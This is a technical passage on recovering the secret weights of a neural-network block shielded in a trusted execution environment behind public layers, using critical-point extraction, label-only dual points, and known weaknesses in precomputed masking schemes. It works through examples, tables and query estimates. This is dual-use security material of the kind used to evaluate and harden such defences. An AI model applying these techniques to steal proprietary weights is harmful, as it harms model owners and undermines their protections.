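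With three or more hidden layers, neither the rows nor the columns of a jump directly give the weights of a neuron in a middle layer, so the attacker has to recover the preceding layers first. Direct access to the block's input still avoids the errors and loss of control that the public prefix would add.

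## A shielded block reached only through the public layers

A TEE can reject activations that the public prefix did not produce. For example, it can verify the GPU's results with Freivalds' algorithm. Li and colleagues describe a simpler check, in which the TEE sends the GPU the same computation several times at random intervals and compares the results. It masks each copy differently so that an attacker cannot recognise the repeats and tamper with them all in the same way. With such a check, the attacker chooses only the network's input x, and the block receives the activation vector a(x) that the prefix computes from it.

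### The same attack with exact earlier layers

An attacker facing a shielded block behind public layers is in the same position as one who has already recovered the first few layers of a secret network, except that the public layers needed no queries to recover and pass on no errors. The attacker can calculate the vector that enters the block for any input, and can exclude the points where neurons in the public layers switch from the search.

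Liu and colleagues measured how much knowing the earlier layers exactly helps an attack recover a later one. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, they attacked each layer twice, once with the true earlier layers and once with the earlier layers the attack had recovered. The table gives the share of effective weights (those that can affect the output) recovered in each layer.

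| Layer attacked | True earlier layers | Recovered earlier layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 5 | at least 93% | 91.6% |
| 6 | at least 93% | 89.6% |
| 7 | at least 93% | 76.4% |
| 8 | 93.8% | not reached |

Exact earlier layers raised coverage (the share of inputs that no missing weight affects) from 73.5% to 91.8% in the CIFAR-10 network with eight neurons per layer. In the MNIST network of the same width, coverage stayed at about 74%. More accurate earlier layers do not expose that network's eight unreachable weights.

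### What the prefix can deliver

An attacker who reaches the block through the public layers can send it only the vectors those layers produce, whereas direct access would allow any vector. If the public layers end in a ReLU, every entry of these vectors is zero or positive, and often about half are zero. The attacker also has few degrees of freedom in choosing them, about 68 for a block placed after the fourth hidden layer of the 256-neuron-wide classifier of Canales-Martínez and colleagues.

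That number is a local rank, because it describes small changes around one input. The global span covers all the activations the prefix can produce from any input, and it can be much larger. For example, suppose a prefix has a single input x and two outputs, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Near any nonzero x, only one output can change, so the local rank is 1. But x = 1 gives (1, 0) and x = −1 gives (0, 1), and these vectors span the plane.

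A low local rank limits what the attacker can learn at one critical point, and the global span limits the total they can learn from all the points.

### Combining points that each show little

Suppose a neuron in the block's first layer has incoming weights v and bias b. At every critical point of this neuron,

v·a + b = 0,

where a is the activation vector that the prefix produces there. The attacker can calculate a, so each critical point gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. Carlini and colleagues used these equations to refine weights they had already estimated. They also work when the local rank is too low for a first estimate.

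Suppose the attacker has found four critical points of a neuron with v = (1, −2, 3, 1) and b = −1.

| Activations at the critical point | Equation | Weights that can affect local measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | v1 + b = 0 | v1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | v4 + b = 0 | v4 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | v2 + v3 + b = 0 | v2 and v3 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 3·v1 + v2 + b = 0 | v1 and v2 |

The neuron's overall scale is arbitrary, so the attacker can set b = −1. The first two equations give v1 = 1 and v4 = 1. The fourth gives v2 = 1 − 3 = −2, and the third then gives v3 = 1 + 2 = 3. The attacker has recovered all four weights, although no point showed more than two of them. Setting b = +1 instead would have negated the weights, so the neuron's sign is still unknown.

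The attacker can compare v4 with the other weights through the bias, which appears in every equation and acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Merging partial signatures by their shared weights would not have worked here, because the point (0, 0, 0, 1) shows only v4, and no other point shows it.

Four equations in five unknowns always have a nonzero solution, even if the points come from different neurons, so the attacker needs a fifth point to check the result. A fifth point with activations (0, 2, 1, 2) gives −4 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 0, as it should if it comes from the same neuron. A critical point with activations (1, 1, 1, 0) would give 1, so it would have to come from another neuron.

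In general, if the attacker uses only the points' positions, a neuron with d incoming weights needs d points, and at least one more to confirm that they belong together. With 512 weights, testing groups of 513 points would be hopeless. Local slopes make the grouping manageable because, as in the second layer of a wide block, each point provides a net gain of r equations, where r is the number of degrees of freedom at that point.

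This gives an estimate of the queries needed for the 512-2048-512 block considered earlier, if the attacker can see its outputs. Suppose the prefix leaves 128 degrees of freedom. Four points then give as many equations as unknowns, and a fifth confirms the match. Measuring the slopes on both sides of a point takes 2·(128 + 1) = 258 queries, compared with 1,026 when the attacker can vary all 512 inputs. Each point therefore provides a quarter as much information and takes about a quarter as many queries.

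If each prefix output were independently on at half the points, about 16 of a neuron's 512 weights would still be hidden after five points, and an average of half a weight after ten. Ten points for each of the 2,048 neurons take about 5.3 million queries, two and a half times as many as with direct access, not counting the search for critical points. Real prefixes will require more points, because some of their neurons are almost always off.

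### Weights the attacker cannot recover

If one of the prefix's outputs never turns on, the attacker cannot learn the block's weights for that output from any query. A fixed relation between outputs has a similar effect. Suppose the second and third activations in the example are always equal. The attacker then cannot reach the point (3, 1, 0, 0), and the other three equations determine only the sum v2 + v3 = 1. The attacker might recover (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1) instead of (1, −2, 3, 1).

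Behind the same prefix, this replacement is exact, because the second and third activations are always equal there and the two sets of weights then give the same value. The copy therefore works without the information that the attacker could not get, but it can fail behind a different prefix. If the designer later releases a version whose prefix can produce (3, 1, 0, 0), the copied neuron has the value 2.5 for those activations, while the true one has the value 0.

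Such weights are common in the networks that Liu and colleagues attacked using the true earlier layers. In the eight-neuron-wide CIFAR-10 network, 98 of the 121 weights they failed to recover had no effect anywhere in the search box. In the MNIST network of the same width, 104 of the 123 unrecovered weights had no effect there. A smaller input range, such as pixel values from 0 to 1, would probably increase these numbers, and a copy used only on images would not need the additional weights without effect either.

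The copy does, however, need the unreachable weights. In the earlier one-input example, the critical points of the neuron ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) − 1 never reveal its second weight. Suppose ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 2) are the prefix's outputs and the block doubles the neuron's output. The slope of the block's output then rises from 0 to 2 at x = 1, and from 2 to 4 at x = 2. The attacker knows the second bend comes from the prefix, since ReLU(x − 2) turns on there. Both bends have size 2, so the neuron's two incoming weights must be equal.

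An attacker should therefore keep the prefix's bends after setting them aside in the search, because each one shows how strongly the block responds to a particular prefix output. If many block neurons are on, the bend mixes their weights, and the attacker needs several outputs or several such bends to separate them. Nobody appears to have tested this on a trained network.

### What the attacker sees of the result

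The attacker's method depends on whether they see the block's own output, only the network's final scores, or only a label. Any of these is possible when the tail is public. If the tail runs unmasked on the owner's GPU, the owner can read the block's output directly, because it is the tail's input. To hide that output, the TEE has to mask it and every later value from which the owner could calculate it.

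| Visible result | Bends the attacker encounters | What stays hidden behind the same prefix and tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block output | prefix and block | incoming weights outside the global span |
| Final scores | prefix, block and tail | also differences in the block's output that the tail removes |
| Label | only those that bend a decision boundary | also differences that never change the label |

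The easiest case is when the attacker sees the block's output. The tail's bends do not appear there, and if the block has one hidden layer, the attacker can group critical points by the outgoing weights that their jumps reveal.

The attacker can also get around the low local rank by combining measurements from several regions of the prefix. This works because the block's output remains the same affine function of a as long as no block neuron switches, even if prefix neurons do. For example, suppose the prefix outputs a1 = ReLU(x) and a2 = ReLU(−x), and the block computes 3·ReLU(2a1 + a2 + 1), whose neuron is always on. The inputs x = 1 and x = 2 give the outputs 9 and 15, so the coefficient of a1 is 6 and the constant is 3. The attacker can't learn the coefficient of a2 near x = 1, because a2 is 0 there. At x = −1, a1 is 0, a2 is 1 and the output is 6, so the coefficient of a2 is 3.

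Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees the unmasked inputs and outputs of a shielded convolutional layer can recover the layer by solving linear equations. For a block that also contains non-linear layers, they suggest that the attacker could train a substitute on the observed input-output pairs. They present both methods as reasons to mask the block's inputs and outputs, and did not test either as an attack on the block's weights.

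The linear path that corrects wrong signs in a one-hidden-layer block also works here, because the attacker can fit it on reachable activations.

When the attacker sees only the final scores, the tail stands between them and the block. The tail's neurons add their own bends, and the attacker cannot calculate where these occur until they know the block. They need filters like those of Liu and colleagues to avoid mistaking the tail's critical points for the block's. Once they have a candidate for the block, they can run the whole network themselves and check whether the tail bends where the candidate predicts.

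A known tail also determines which of the block's outgoing weights matter. Let the block be the two-output toy network,

y1 = 3·ReLU(z1) − 2·ReLU(z2) and y2 = ReLU(z1) + 4·ReLU(z2),

and suppose the attacker has already recovered z1 and z2. If the tail returns y1 + y2, they see 4·ReLU(z1) + 2·ReLU(z2). They cannot tell how each coefficient divides between the two outputs, but any division gives the same final score.

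If the tail returns ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2), the attacker learns more. At (2, 1) both outputs are positive, and the coefficients are again 4 and 2. At (5/3, 10/3), y1 is −3, so the tail sets it to zero and the coefficients are 1 and 4. Subtracting the second set from the first gives 3 and −2, the weights of y1. The attacker can't tell which output is which, but the order doesn't affect the copy because this tail applies ReLU to each output and adds the results.

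An attacker who knows the tail can stop recovering weights at the last layer of the block, instead of having to recover the tail's weights too. Knowing the tail does not give the attacker any more control over the block's inputs.

When the attacker sees only labels, it can use only dual points, so a block neuron that never bends a decision boundary stays hidden, as z1 did in the three-class toy network.

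If the output layer is public, the attacker does not have to recover it and can also use it to fix a scale that labels alone do not determine. In that network, labels gave the two output weights and the threshold of the low–medium boundary only as the ratio 3 : −2 : 3. If the threshold of 3 is public, the weights must be 3 and −2. If the TEE shields the output layer as well, the attacker can recover it from labels with the method of Canales-Martínez and Santos.

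The public prefix also reduces the number of queries per dual point, which was about 300,000 for a network with 3,072 inputs. The prefix passes on only r independent changes, so each normal must lie in the span of the r corresponding input directions. With r = 68, finding each normal takes 67 bisections, and the two normals at a dual point take about 6,700 queries in total. This estimate assumes that bisection is noise-free and runs to about 50 bits, and that the prefix does not switch between the test points.

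Zhang and colleagues regard label-only output as the realistic case for phone apps. They checked the three most downloaded Android apps for each of eight machine-learning tasks, and all 24 returned only a label. The apps still calculated scores internally, so the designer would have to keep those scores inside the TEE.

### What crosses the boundary in practice

Masking the block's input does not help if everything before the block is public, because the owner can run the prefix and calculate a(x) without looking at the boundary. It does help if an earlier secret block contributes to a(x). Masking the output removes information in either case, as long as the tail's later values do not reveal it.

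*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* by Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) compares how several schemes send activations from the TEE to the GPU. ShadowNet and SLIP add a random mask to the activations first. TransLinkGuard, a scheme for language models, adds a mask and then shuffles the entries. SOTER sends the activations unmasked, so the owner can read what leaves the TEE.

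A mask is secure only if the TEE never reuses it. To remove a mask m after the GPU has multiplied by a weight matrix W, the TEE needs the product m·W, which takes as much computation as the layer being offloaded. Designers therefore precompute a few masks and their products, and generate new masks as random combinations of them. These masks all lie in a small, fixed subspace, which an attacker can find by observing enough of them. Saini and colleagues used this weakness to recover the secrets of one layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes, without looking for critical points.

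They also used it to defeat the checks in SOTER and a similar scheme, TSQP. Both schemes mix test vectors with known answers into the data they send to the GPU, and generate the tests from ten fixed vectors. An attacker who can recognise the tests can answer them correctly and tamper with everything else. The attacker could then choose the block's inputs directly and would no longer be limited to activations that the prefix produces.

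Other attacks do not use the block's behaviour. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* breaks ArrowCloak, a scheme that exposes transformed weights to the GPU, without querying the protected model. The attack assumes that the designer fine-tuned the model from a public one.

**Low precision.** TEESlice converts activations to 8-bit numbers before masking them. If the block's inputs are this coarse, the attacker still knows them exactly but cannot adjust them finely enough to reach a critical point. Suppose activations change in steps of 0.1, and a neuron with one visible weight is off at 1.0 and on at 1.1. The attacker learns only that −b/v1 lies between 1.0 and 1.1. Each pair of neighbouring activations gives two inequalities instead of one equation, so the attacker needs many pairs to narrow the range of possible weights. With a 32-bit prefix, the steps are much finer, and the rounding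 adds no error to a because the owner can read the rounded values on their own GPU.

**Smooth activations.** A block with smooth activations has no critical points, so it requires the methods based on curvature. Smooth activations in the prefix are a much smaller problem. They make the activations follow a curve as x moves along a line, which adds to the second difference that the attacker measures at a critical point. This added amount shrinks with the square of the step size, while the jump from a ReLU shrinks only in proportion to the step size. If both have coefficients of about 1, a step of 10^−5 gives a jump of about 10^−5 and a disturbance of about 10^−10. The search must still change, because its formula for predicting a bend works only for straight pieces.

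Zhang and colleagues assumed a query limit of 1% of the number of training examples, which is 500 for CIFAR-10. Finding one dual point would take more than ten times as many queries. However, the limit describes a typical attacker, and the TEE does not enforce it. To rely on it, a designer would need a query counter that the owner cannot reset.

Without a counter, the device's speed limits the number of queries. On a desktop computer with an Intel TEE, a ResNet18 network processed about 64 images per second under TEESlice and 7.7 when the whole model ran inside the TEE. Liu and colleagues needed about 128 million queries to recover the signatures of the eighth layer in a 16-neuron-wide MNIST network, even when given the true earlier layers. That many queries would take 23 days at 64 per second and more than six months at 7.7. The two experiments used very different networks, so these times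 give only a rough idea of the scale.

### Tests on shielded blocks

A limited search of papers posted since June 2024 found no experiment using critical-point extraction on a block inside a TEE, though one may exist.

The closest evidence for a block behind a public prefix comes from Liu and colleagues. Their tests with the true earlier layers pose the same mathematical problem, but the prefixes were fully connected, mostly 8 or 16 neurons wide, and computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Liu and colleagues also treated the layers after the target as unknown instead of using a public tail. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used a network 256 neurons wide but recovered only the signs.

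The prefix of a real image classifier would be far larger. The first convolutional layer of a ResNet18 adapted to CIFAR-10 typically has 64 channels of 32 by 32 values, or 65,536 ReLUs in that layer alone. A search line through the input space could cross tens of thousands of their boundaries. The attacker can calculate every crossing, but the stretches between them may be too short to measure slopes in 32-bit arithmetic. An attacker who sees the block's output can measure across the crossings, because the output depends on x only through a. An attacker who sees just the final scores can do this only while the tail's neurons also keep their states.

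The attacks on transformer blocks ran in software and used direct queries to the blocks. Zhang and colleagues measured TEESlice's speed on real TEE hardware, but in their attacks they only trained substitute models.
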